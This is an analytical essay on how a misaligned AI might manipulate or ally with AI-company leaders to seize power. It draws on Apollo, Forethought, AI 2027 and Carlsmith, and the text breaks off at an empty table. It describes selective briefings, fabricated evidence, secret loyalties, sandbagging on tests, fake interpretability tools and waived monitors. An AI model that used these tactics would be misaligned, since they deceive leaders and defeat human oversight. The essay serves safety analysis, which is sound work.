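# How a misaligned AI could use an AI company's leaders to seize power

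## What the threat is, and what an AI company's leaders control

An AI system with its own goals could gain power by influencing the leaders of the company that built it. In this scenario, the system works inside the company as a programmer, researcher and adviser, and steers the chief executive or a few other senior figures towards seizing control of the company, a government or more. The seizure also strengthens the system's position, for example by giving it more computing power or leaving fewer people able to retrain it. The companies concerned are the few that build the most capable models, known as frontier AI companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

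A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A "goal" here means an outcome that the system's actions push towards across many situations, whatever is going on inside it. Developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than specifying its goals directly, and what it learns to pursue can differ from what they meant to reward. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out that no company yet has a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. Misalignment can also stay hidden. They report that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

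Companies usually put a new model to work internally first, often before any release. This is called internal deployment. A company's AI workforce is the many copies of AI models that do its research, coding, analysis and advising. Most run as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Thousands of agents can be copies of one trained model, so an unintended goal that the model acquired in training may be present in all of them.

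In a human power grab, one person or a small group illegitimately seizes control of a company, a state or more. In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than people hold decisive power. A human power grab can lead to an AI takeover if, for example, a chief executive seizes a government with the help of an AI workforce that later stops obeying.

### Three cases

An AI can steer a leader without the leader knowing it. For example, a chief executive might start each day with an AI-written briefing on rival companies. The system that writes it has picked up, in training, a tendency to protect its own access to computing power. Every item in the briefing is true, but the system puts reports of rivals pulling ahead at the top and leaves out reports of their setbacks. After some months the chief executive decides that only emergency control of the company, free of the board, can prevent a disaster,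 and believes they reached this conclusion independently.

The leader may instead cooperate knowingly. Suppose an internal test shows the same chief executive that the system has aims of its own. The chief executive hides the result and agrees not to retrain the system and to give it a larger share of the data centres. In return, the system will help the chief executive outmanoeuvre the board and, later, the regulators. This is an alliance, in which the leader knows that the AI has its own aims and accepts a share of the gains.

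In the remaining case, the AI is obedient and has no aims beyond its instructions, and only the humans seek power. The chief executive orders it to build the next model with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, and then sells that model to the army. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is mainly about dangers of this kind.

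A misaligned AI could act through leaders in two ways, by steering them without their knowledge or by allying with them. The obedient AI serves as a comparison, showing what a leader could do with the same tools if they had no aims of their own. These cases can be hard to tell apart. A leader who is being steered may begin to suspect it and prefer not to ask. A leader who is sure the AI is obedient may be wrong, because a misaligned AI waiting for an opportunity can behave exactly like an obedient one as long as following instructions suits its aims.

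### What leaders can order

People still make some of the decisions at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues' examples include approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, loosening the oversight of AI agents, and retiring a model. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety policy officers and safety committees hold the most consequential of these powers, subject to any limits in the company's voting and board rules. An agent can attempt some of the same things covertly. OpenAI's agents, for instance, have launched deployments with the monitoring switched off. Staff treat such an act as a security incident when they discover it, but they carry it out as company policy if a chief executive orders it.

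Leaders decide what the company trains its next model to do and whose instructions that model should put first, and these choices shape everything later models do. Anyone who seizes power needs others to carry out orders, and human subordinates can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. A workforce of AI agents trained to answer to one person would remove that obstacle. If leaders put a misaligned AI in charge of training its successor, it can also pass its own goals on to a more capable model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

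Leaders also decide who may use the strongest models. A chief executive can restrict an unreleased model to a small circle on grounds of security, which leaves everyone else, including the company's own safety staff, without an equally capable system to check or counter what the circle is doing. Leaders also decide which internal systems and data the AI can reach and how much computing power it can use. Computing power may be the most valuable of these. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company with a hundredth of its present computing power would probably progress more slowly than it does now, even if it employed all of the world's most brilliant people.

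Authority over a safety check is enough to waive it. These checks include tests before release, automated monitors that scan what agents do, and rules about which requests a model must refuse. They could expose a misaligned system, and they could stop any system, misaligned or obedient, from helping with a seizure of power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company used this authority protectively in July 2026. After the discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and brought it back under tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The people who can order such a pause can also end it early or decline to order one.

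Leaders also have power over the employees who would object. If a safety researcher resists an AI agent, the agent can argue or work around them, but a chief executive can move the researcher to another team, revoke their access to the systems in question, or fire them. A power grab inside a company requires a fair number of people to help or fail to notice, so removing the few who notice makes it much easier. The company also loses less by removing them than it once would have, if AI agents can take over their work.

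Finally, leaders deal with governments and armed forces in the company's name. They sign contracts, negotiate over regulation and meet heads of state. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia reportedly pressed the US president to turn down an industry-funded regulator (Abdullahi, 2026, *Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang Reportedly Urged Trump to Reject AI Regulator*). That was ordinary lobbying, and it is evidence only that the leaders of AI companies can easily reach a head of state. Such access matters a great deal for seizing a state, because a would-be ruler needs armed forces to help or at least stand aside. A company leader can offer to supply AI systems that those forces come to depend on, which an AI agent has no standing to do openly.

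### How much of the work AI does

By late 2026, AI agents do most of the routine work of building AI. Before February 2025, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026 that share was above 80%. Pistillo and colleagues report that it was above 90% by November.

The volume of code is a crude measure, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. On the company's scale, AI "leads" a piece of work when agents complete most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, when about 30,000 agents were doing research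 and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any category the company measured.

OpenAI instead measures agent effort in eight-hour working days. It says that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent effort for every day of human labour. Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio was 5.7 by November. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

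Agents still do some tasks much better than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. In OpenAI's earlier data, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

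It is harder for outsiders to establish how much all this speeds up the research. The evaluation organisation METR studied the question at Anthropic with unusual access, and AP (2026) summarised its conclusion as being that development was about twice as fast as a year before. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see little of the support for the conclusion.

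### Handoff

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to internally deployed agents, until no people are involved. They divide it into handing off work, review and decisions.

The handoff of work to AI is close to complete, judging by the figures on code, and the handoff of review is almost as far along. AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. After automated filtering, people read about 50 of them, with AI-written summaries. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions went on to human review. Decisions have been handed off least, since people still choose the broad direction of research and give the final yes or no on training runs and releases.

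The pressure to automate further comes from what computing calls Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a process by a factor *s*, and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. However large *s* is, automating 90% of the process makes it at most ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it at most a hundred times as fast. So each further human step that a company removes speeds up the process more than the one before, and a company that keeps its people in place becomes slower and slower relative to rivals that do not. Anthropic has reported that Claude's working sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

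One kind of decision that bears on what leaders control is direction-setting, which means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. AIs have begun to make some of these choices. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

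Authorization means approving steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if they turned out wrong. This power belongs largely to the leaders themselves, but it can pass to agents without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a chief scientist who must approve a release reads a safety assessment, but agents may have built the tests behind it, run the analysis and summarised the findings. The material arrives faster than any person can check it, and Pistillo and colleagues note that people tend to ratify options that others have prepared for them. A person still approves the release, but much of the judgement behind it came from agents. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions, but it has not said which. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

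### AI at the executive's desk

Agents have spread beyond research to the offices that prepare material for executives. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that every department, including legal, finance and recruiting, now uses the company's agent, Codex, as its main AI tool. A contract summary or budget forecast at OpenAI has therefore probably passed through an AI system before a senior person reads it.

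Direct advice to chief executives is much less well documented. The OpenAI figures group employees by department, not rank. Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, discusses the Meta chief executive's experiment with a "personal AI agent" and warns that leaders who rely on such tools risk losing the dissent and competing views that improve decisions. This is only one executive's experiment and one commentator's opinion. OpenAI's research staff seem to use agents little for strategy, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote in August. But volume may be a poor measure of influence, because a recommendation to a board can fit on one page while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines.

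## The case that a leader's power grab is a misaligned AI's easiest route

If a misaligned AI acts without permission, for example by copying itself to servers outside the company, anyone who discovers the attempt has a clear reason to shut the AI down. Some people who study AI takeover therefore think a misaligned AI would do better to work through a person who already has the authority it lacks.

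1. A misaligned AI inside a company has no lawful authority. People can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off.
2. The company's leaders do have authority, including over the AI's own access, monitoring and training.
3. A leader who plots to seize power must trust AI to carry out much of the plot. The leader cannot easily use other people to check the AI, because most people would oppose the plot.
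4. That leader removes safeguards for reasons of their own, since the audits and monitors that could expose a misaligned AI could also expose the plot.
5. The plot therefore hands a misaligned AI the access and secrecy it needs.

A chief executive might decide to seize power for entirely personal reasons, and a misaligned AI would gain by going along. If the AI can also get a leader to make that decision, the opportunity will arise more often.

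The first two premises mostly describe how AI companies already work, although a sufficiently capable AI might not need anyone's authority, an objection the next section discusses. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, which are predictions about how a misaligned AI would behave. Later sections examine whether flattery, selective advice or a manufactured crisis can push a leader to seize power, whether a leader would knowingly accept an AI's help, and whether today's models do any of this.

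### Why a plotter has to trust the AI

The third premise comes from Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups. He made it in an online discussion of the report, replying to a commenter who had suggested that a human takeover might be the lesser evil.

The commenter supposed that an AI takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future, and a human takeover only a tenth of it. A human takeover would also end the race between AI developers, which causes much of the risk of AI takeover. The commenter therefore argued that a human takeover improves the expected outcome if the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. This assumes that human takeovers would replace the same fraction of AI takeovers as of peaceful outcomes.

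Finnveden rejected the assumption, writing that people attempting a coup will "have to trust the AI to seize power" and cannot easily have humans controlling it at the same time. The attempt would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. If the AI instead hands power to the plotters, it was probably well aligned, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that the overall chance of an AI takeover is 30%. By the commenter's reasoning, a human takeover loses 10% of the future's value but prevents an expected loss of 30%. But suppose human takeovers succeed mainly where the AI is obedient, and the chance of an AI takeover in those cases is only 5%. Then a human takeover still loses 10% but prevents an expected loss of only 5%. Where the AI is misaligned, the attempted coup prevents no loss and may cause the AI takeover.

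Another participant doubted that handing power back proves much. If a misaligned AI found people useful for taking over the United States, it might still find them useful the next day and keep working through them while it gathered more power. Finnveden accepted that this was possible. He described a case in which the AIs are almost certain to win in the end but keep a human leader in place for a while because that is convenient for international politics. The leader, meanwhile, believes they are in charge. He thought that whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover was partly a matter of definition. So for the leader, an AI's obedience in the weeks after a coup is weak evidence of its obedience later.

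One commenter in the same discussion called the strategy "divide and rule". A misaligned AI gains influence by offering greedy people chances to increase their own power, as the commenter believed the conquistadors had done. The commenter also listed things a plotter would probably do, and these are the best support for the fourth premise. A plotter might train an advanced AI to hide secret loyalties and pass alignment audits dishonestly, which would teach it the skills it would need to hide goals of its own. The plotter might also deploy AI widely without proper safeguards, get one company's systems into the armed forces, and carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them or having them independently vetted.

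A short story that accompanied Forethought's report follows this pattern closely, although its AI is obedient. Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a US government AI project, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. The AI workforce builds in this loyalty, outside testers find nothing, and the army buys the systems. Reeves becomes head of state. If the adviser had been misaligned, every step up to the coup could have looked the same to him. He had no researchers left to examine it, and the new systems could have been secretly loyal to the adviser instead.

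Checking the AI seems to become much harder for a plotter, though not impossible. They could order a thorough audit before the plot begins, when honest staff would willingly help, but it would not cover models trained later. They could bring a few specialists into the conspiracy, but each is another person who might talk. They could also use another company's model to review the AI's work, but that model would have to see the plan, and it might refuse to help or alert the company that runs it.

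If the argument is right, many precautions against a human power grab also protect against a misaligned AI. The "divide and rule" commenter pointed out that measures to stop insiders from planting secret loyalties would also make it harder for an AI, and any people it manipulates, to pass its goals on to the next model. The same commenter guessed, however, that merging all AI development into one central project would lower the risk from misalignment but raise the risk of a human takeover.

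### How leaders come to defer in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of how leaders might come to trust a misaligned AI is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies, governments and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people. It is a set of informed guesses, so its usefulness here depends on whether each step is plausible.

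In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined technical questions, where researchers can tell true answers from false ones and train it accordingly. On questions without a clear answer, it still tells users what they want to hear. When staff ask about the AI race, it mentions some serious theoretical concerns but says current methods seem to be working well.

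By June the company has begun to use Agent-3 for strategy, including how to allocate resources and manage relations with the government. People are reluctant to defer to it at first, but they become less sceptical as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. Agent-3's sycophancy makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge. A leader who trusts it equally on those decisions is relying on it where it has no record.

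The next model, Agent-4, is misaligned and secretly plans to make its successor serve its own goals. In September the company gets several warnings. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when testers add random noise to it, which suggests it has been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that scan its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover when its work doesn't call for them. The safety team asks to stop using the model. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

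After a whistleblower leaks the warning, executives and government officials form a joint Oversight Committee. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which the AI gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

In the scenario's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Drawing on the company's messages and email, Agent-5 is better at internal politics than any group of people. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears, while quickly producing evidence that earns trust. For example, it builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test case, then falsely reports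 that the model's thoughts are harmless.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this persuasion would be hard. In their scenario, the committee decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" when China offers large concessions in return for a pause.

By the end of 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 directly, and most of those with access talk to it for hours a day. The few who refuse lose ground to rivals who use it. Agent-5 influences these people by adjusting its advice and trading favours among them. A few critics notice that it plays down arguments for actions that would harm its interests, but again their evidence is only circumstantial. In 2028, it convinces the US military that China is building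 terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same case about the US in Beijing. The American commanders overcome their discomfort and let the AIs act without human approval. By 2030, the AIs no longer need humans and kill nearly all of them.

No leader stages a coup in this ending. Agent-5 gets what it needs from officials who mostly believe they are doing their jobs. The scenario therefore supports only part of the argument, that a misaligned AI is safer working through people with authority than acting without that authority. Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in late 2027, but people might still cut its power, so it takes the slower and more reliable course. For similar reasons, Agent-4 never tries to escape its data centre. As long as it appears trustworthy, it will keep gaining responsibility and will get the chance to design its successor.

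Even if ordinary trust is enough, a misaligned AI could benefit from a power grab because lawful leaders, though they may be easy to reassure, leave other people able to say no. In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee sees the same evidence but votes 6–4 the other way, and investigators then catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. Only two members had to change sides for that to happen. A chief executive who had already pushed the committee aside would have spared Agent-4 that risk.

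### What might stop the plot

The slowdown ending also contains an objection to the argument. In a chapter titled "Tempted by Power", the heads of several AI companies and a group of government officials jointly control the strongest models. A few of them fantasise about taking over the world, perhaps by planting secret loyalties in the models. Nobody goes through with it, because some of those in a position to act have scruples and others fear that their human allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AIs would betray them. OpenBrain has also gone back to models that reason in readable English, which makes a planted loyalty harder to conceal.

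A leader plotting to seize power with an AI's help has to trust the AI. That makes the plot useful to a misaligned AI, but it also gives a sensible leader a reason to stay out of it. This suggests the danger is greatest with leaders who wrongly believe their AI is obedient. It also gives a misaligned AI a reason to appear as obedient as possible to the people most likely to seize power.

People plotting to seize power may also not recognise that they are doing so. *AI 2027* suggests that even in private they would call it self-defence. An executive might reason that the President will soon make the AIs personally loyal to himself, so the executive must act first and sort out the rest later. The President might think the same about the executive, whom nobody elected. These fears would make each more inclined to act on an exaggerated report of the other's plans, which an AI adviser could supply.

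One reader asked why Agent-4 does nothing to influence the committee's vote, when it could have given better advice to the faction that wanted to continue or leaked past wrongdoing by members who favoured safety. One of the scenario's writers called this the best objection so far. The writer replied that Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but not good enough at corporate politics to be sure of the outcome, and that no player had tried these tactics in their wargames. If political skill does arrive later than research skill, a company's AI could for a time be capable enough to be dangerous but still poor at steering leaders. Misalignment discovered in that period would be much easier to deal with.

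### The one false claim

By late 2027, Agent-5 is superhuman at politics. An essay from early 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, explains why an AI might not need to be that good to persuade people. It describes an adviser who is nearly always right, so it is in the listener's own interest to trust it, and the listener has difficulty noticing when a particular claim is wrong.

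Its main example is a busy politician whose AI reports that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. Over the following month, other evidence seems to confirm this. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report, which the AI fabricated, includes charts that portray the adviser's foreign policy suggestions as consistently misguided. Angry constituent emails, some of them synthetic, arrive about the issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI offers the weakest ones available.

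The politician has also learned to listen to the AI. They once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from past results, shows how convincing such a record can look. If *n* claims out of *n* have proved true, the estimated chance that the next one is true is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 200 correct claims, that is 201/202, or about 99.5%. But the rule applies only if the next claim is of the same sort as the earlier ones, and an AI that is accurate in order to win trust can choose when to mislead. Two hundred good forecasts about budgets and product launches are very weak evidence of whether a board member is disloyal. Random spot checks are also unlikely to catch a single false claim if the leader verifies only one claim in twenty, since the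 chance of picking the false one is just 5%.

Much of the pressure on a leader to believe an AI's claim is unrelated to the claim itself. The people around the leader use the same system and come to share its conclusions. The AI can also repeat a point in many forms and present it as good for the leader's position. Because careful checking takes time, the essay predicts that people who distrust their AI will lose out to those who don't. Officials who habitually seek the truth are the hardest for the AI to exploit, but according to the essay, most officials probably won't make the effort.

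In some respects, the head of an AI company can check a model's answers more easily than a politician can, by consulting technical staff, internal records and perhaps older models. But if the staff rely on the same model, their second opinion may come from it too.

The essay expects that a powerful AI could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a trusted colleague, but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. For most executives, seizing a government is much more than slightly crazy. An AI might still get a leader there in stages that each looked reasonable after the last, such as removing a disloyal colleague, then keeping a plan from the board, then ignoring the board's decision. The essay's example is fictional, so it cannot show whether real people can be led that far.

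The essay also deliberately assumes a bad case, in which developers struggle to train models to do what they want, different models collude, and nobody has put protections in place. If a competing AI were willing and able to expose the lie, the politician might find out. Even then, the politician might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary AI mistake, or side with the AI they already trusted.

The essay cites tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe, as evidence that false beliefs survive correction. The executives had a large financial stake in that claim, so the example is better evidence for the influence of self-interest than for the influence of a trusted adviser. A leader who stands to gain from a power grab would have a similar interest in believing that one was necessary.

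A company's checks against hacking or sabotage may not catch an AI that manipulates its leaders. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) treats an internal model's attempts to sway employees' decisions as a threat that needs its own safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

### Harari's paranoid ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar argument about states in *Nexus* (2024). He thinks the easiest way for an AI to gain power is to win over a paranoid ruler, rather than break out of a laboratory. When one person makes all the important decisions, whoever controls what that person hears can control the state. Harari's example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard.

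Even a paranoid ruler might trust a misaligned AI. Such a ruler mainly fears people who might want to take power, so an AI adviser with no army, family or visible ambition could seem like the only safe one, especially if it keeps finding real traitors.

Harari adds that this is harder where power is dispersed. An AI that had won the confidence of an American president would still face Congress, the courts, the state governors and the press. Similarly, if a company's board can overrule its chief executive and its safety staff can stop a release, the AI would have to win over many people who watch one another, or find a leader willing to get rid of them.

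## Two opposing views: the leader is the main danger, or the AI has no use for one

Some critics of the idea that a misaligned AI would work through a leader think the leader is the main danger, because an ambitious chief executive could seize power with perfectly obedient AI. Others doubt that a misaligned AI would use a leader, since it might do better by acting alone or within the law. Some in this second group also doubt that AI systems will scheme at all.

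### An ambitious leader with obedient AI

Forethought's report on coups makes the fullest case for worrying about the leader. It starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, including soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could weaken this protection.

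1. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
2. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are very hard to detect.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

An openly loyal AI workforce could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The AI will then carry out orders that are unethical but legal, which could include an order to plant a secret loyalty in the next model.

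In April 2025, Forethought thought planting a secret loyalty in a major model would be very difficult, because it would take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. It expected this difficulty to shrink as AI took over the work, and AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Outside auditors could also be at a disadvantage, because the AI they use to look for a secret loyalty may be weaker than the AI that planted it.

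Exclusive access may be the easiest of the three for a chief executive to arrange. They could demand unmonitored use of the strongest model, citing productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. A model secretly loyal to them could also do badly on capability tests on purpose, so that outsiders underestimate its abilities.

These risks reinforce one another. An openly loyal workforce can build secretly loyal models, and those models can give the leader's opponents misleading advice on technical and strategic questions. Misleading opponents this way is as useful to a human plotter as to a misaligned AI. The plotter also doesn't need to control a whole army. Some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 needed only a few battalions, because the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

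Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power would do so only if they happened to get an easy chance. It offers this as a reason for hope, since modest safeguards could prevent most such chances. But it also suggests that an AI adviser could matter even to an already ambitious leader, by pointing out a chance the leader would have missed.

### The chief-executive scenario

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a more detailed story of this kind, set at OpenBrain, the invented company in the group's *AI 2027*. The chief executive founded OpenBrain to cure diseases and perhaps achieve immortality, but he also likes being in control. By July 2027 he fears that a panicking government will nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence.

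He has private use of a version of the model Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He discusses with it whether the company's future models could be secretly loyal to him, and the more they talk, the more convinced he becomes that the plan might work. In August he goes ahead. A few submissive employees give him the extra access he needs, believing it is for a confidential investigation into insider threats. When the government later sets up an oversight committee, it takes charge of Agent-4, a model that already serves him. Some committee members consider grabbing more power, and Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

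The AI Futures Project assumes that developers solve alignment in time, so the strongest models have the goals their developers intend. It also assumes that checking a model's goals is harder than setting them, which is why nobody catches the plot. In its scenario, one company has a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive. The project admits that the two assumptions about goals are in tension, because if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is unclear how developers could be sure they gave it the right ones. It thinks the assumption that alignment is solved may well be false.

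Members of the team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming no AI takeover happens. Including small groups of plotters would raise the estimate. Comparing this danger with others requires adjusting for the chance of an AI takeover. If that chance were 30%, for example, the overall range would be 1.4% to 14%. The estimate also excludes every case in which an AI helps a chief executive to power and then discards them, because those cases end in an AI takeover.

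The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It also expects chief executives to have less opportunity if alignment proves so hard that governments have to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would then be watching the companies closely. That argument doesn't apply if a company's models are misaligned and nobody realises it.

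People who consider the leader the greater danger can also believe that a human takeover would be at least as bad as an AI takeover. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) tentatively leans towards the view that it would be worse.

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), describes a trade-off between two dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task. A misaligned AGI might take over by itself, while an aligned one would do what its operators want, and some operators may want to rule. The paper argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to a would-be dictator.

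They add that nobody can reliably use an AGI for their own plans unless it is aligned to some degree. This seems right for a plan that runs for decades. But a coup might need the AI's cooperation for only a few months, and a misaligned AI could carry out a leader's plan faithfully for as long as the plan also suited its own goals.

### An adviser with two possible motives

Forethought's story of Nathan Reeves shows how hard it would be to tell which kind of AI a leader has. Reeves fears the Pentagon, but he has no plan until his AI adviser proposes the secret loyalty.

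An obedient adviser might propose this because Reeves has made clear that he wants to keep control, and a secret loyalty would let him. A misaligned adviser might propose the same thing because it gives the AI workforce control over the goals that every later model is trained to have. Later models obey him in both cases, at least until he has taken power.

A careful observer could check whether Reeves raised the fear himself or the adviser's briefings encouraged it, and whether the adviser offered less drastic remedies, such as going to Congress or sharing control of the project with other agencies. The vignette mentions no such remedies. One-sided advice would be a warning sign, but it would not prove that the adviser was misaligned, because an obedient model with a strong tendency to please its user might give the same advice.

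The AI Futures Project makes the same point about the fictional chief executive in its scenario. A takeover using aligned AI and one in which the AI is exploiting him would "look basically identical from the outside". He would need to be unreasonably confident in his AI to go ahead, and the project hopes this will deter real leaders. Forethought also acknowledges that people might unwittingly attempt a coup with misaligned AI, and that the coup might succeed for a time before the AI took power for itself.

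The two dangers share most of their steps. Someone who considers the leader the main danger has to assume that the AI is really obedient, and a leader who is plotting to seize power would have trouble checking that.

### What a successful coup would reveal

Finnveden and his co-authors on Forethought's report disagree about how reassuring it would be if a coup succeeded and the leader still seemed to be in charge a month later. Finnveden thinks the remaining risk of an AI takeover would be much lower, partly because companies inside the country would no longer be racing each other and partly because an AI that hands over power is probably aligned.

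A co-author was not persuaded, arguing that the race between countries would continue, probably recklessly, and that a misaligned AI might keep a useful leader in place for a while. The co-author's strongest point was that a world where such a coup could happen has probably neglected basic work on alignment too. It would have neglected practical ways to make a coup harder, such as better information security and audits of models for hidden goals, even though almost nobody wants a coup.

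Finnveden replied that an AI capable of a coup might soon also be capable of ending the international race, if its country had a big lead. He agreed that this would not work if the race was very close.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows what the rest of the disagreement depends on. Let *m* be the chance, before the coup, that the AI is misaligned. Let *a* be the chance that an aligned AI leaves the leader in charge, and *b* the chance that a misaligned AI does. After a coup that leaves the leader in charge, the chance that the AI is misaligned is

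*mb* / (*mb* + (1 − *m*)*a*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned AI would leave the leader in charge 90% of the time. If a misaligned AI would do so only 10% of the time, then seeing the leader still in charge lowers the chance of misalignment to 10%, and Finnveden is right to be reassured. If a misaligned AI would do so 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 40%.

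The point about neglect affects the starting figure. If the possibility of a coup alone raises the chance of misalignment from 50% to 70%, the final figures become 21% and 61%. At 61%, the leader should be more worried after a successful coup than before anyone knew one was possible.

How often a misaligned AI would keep a leader in place probably depends on how useful the leader still is to it. A human head of state can sign treaties and command officers who would not take orders from a machine. As those uses disappear, the AI's continued obedience becomes better evidence that it is aligned. But the leader can't directly observe whether they are in charge, only that the AI does what they ask, and it may do so because it has learned to shape their requests.

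### How an AI's options affect its choice

Sceptics of the steering argument ask whether the AI would gain anything from a leader's help. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend. Usually, this requires an AI that can make plans and carry them out, and that cares about some outcome in the world over a long enough period for power to be useful. An AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, for example, would not have time to take over a data centre and use it for the task.

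Going rogue must also be the AI's best option overall. Carlsmith compares the best rogue option with the best option that stays within bounds. His example is an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on five things:

- how likely she is to succeed
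- how much she wants the money, given the life she would have to lead afterwards
- how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved
- how much she fears getting caught
- how content she is with her present job.

He calls the last four ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction. As a rough expected value, with *p* the chance of success, going rogue is worth it if

*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

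A leader's help could change every term on the left. The AI would have to share the gains, which would make success less valuable to it. But it would be more likely to succeed, because the leader can waive checks. Most of its actions would be ordinary advice or obedience, so training against lying or hacking might not stop it. If the plot failed, people might blame the leader and conclude that the AI had only followed orders. The invented numbers below show how these changes could combine.

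| Option | Chance of success | Ambition | Inhibition | Failure aversion | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
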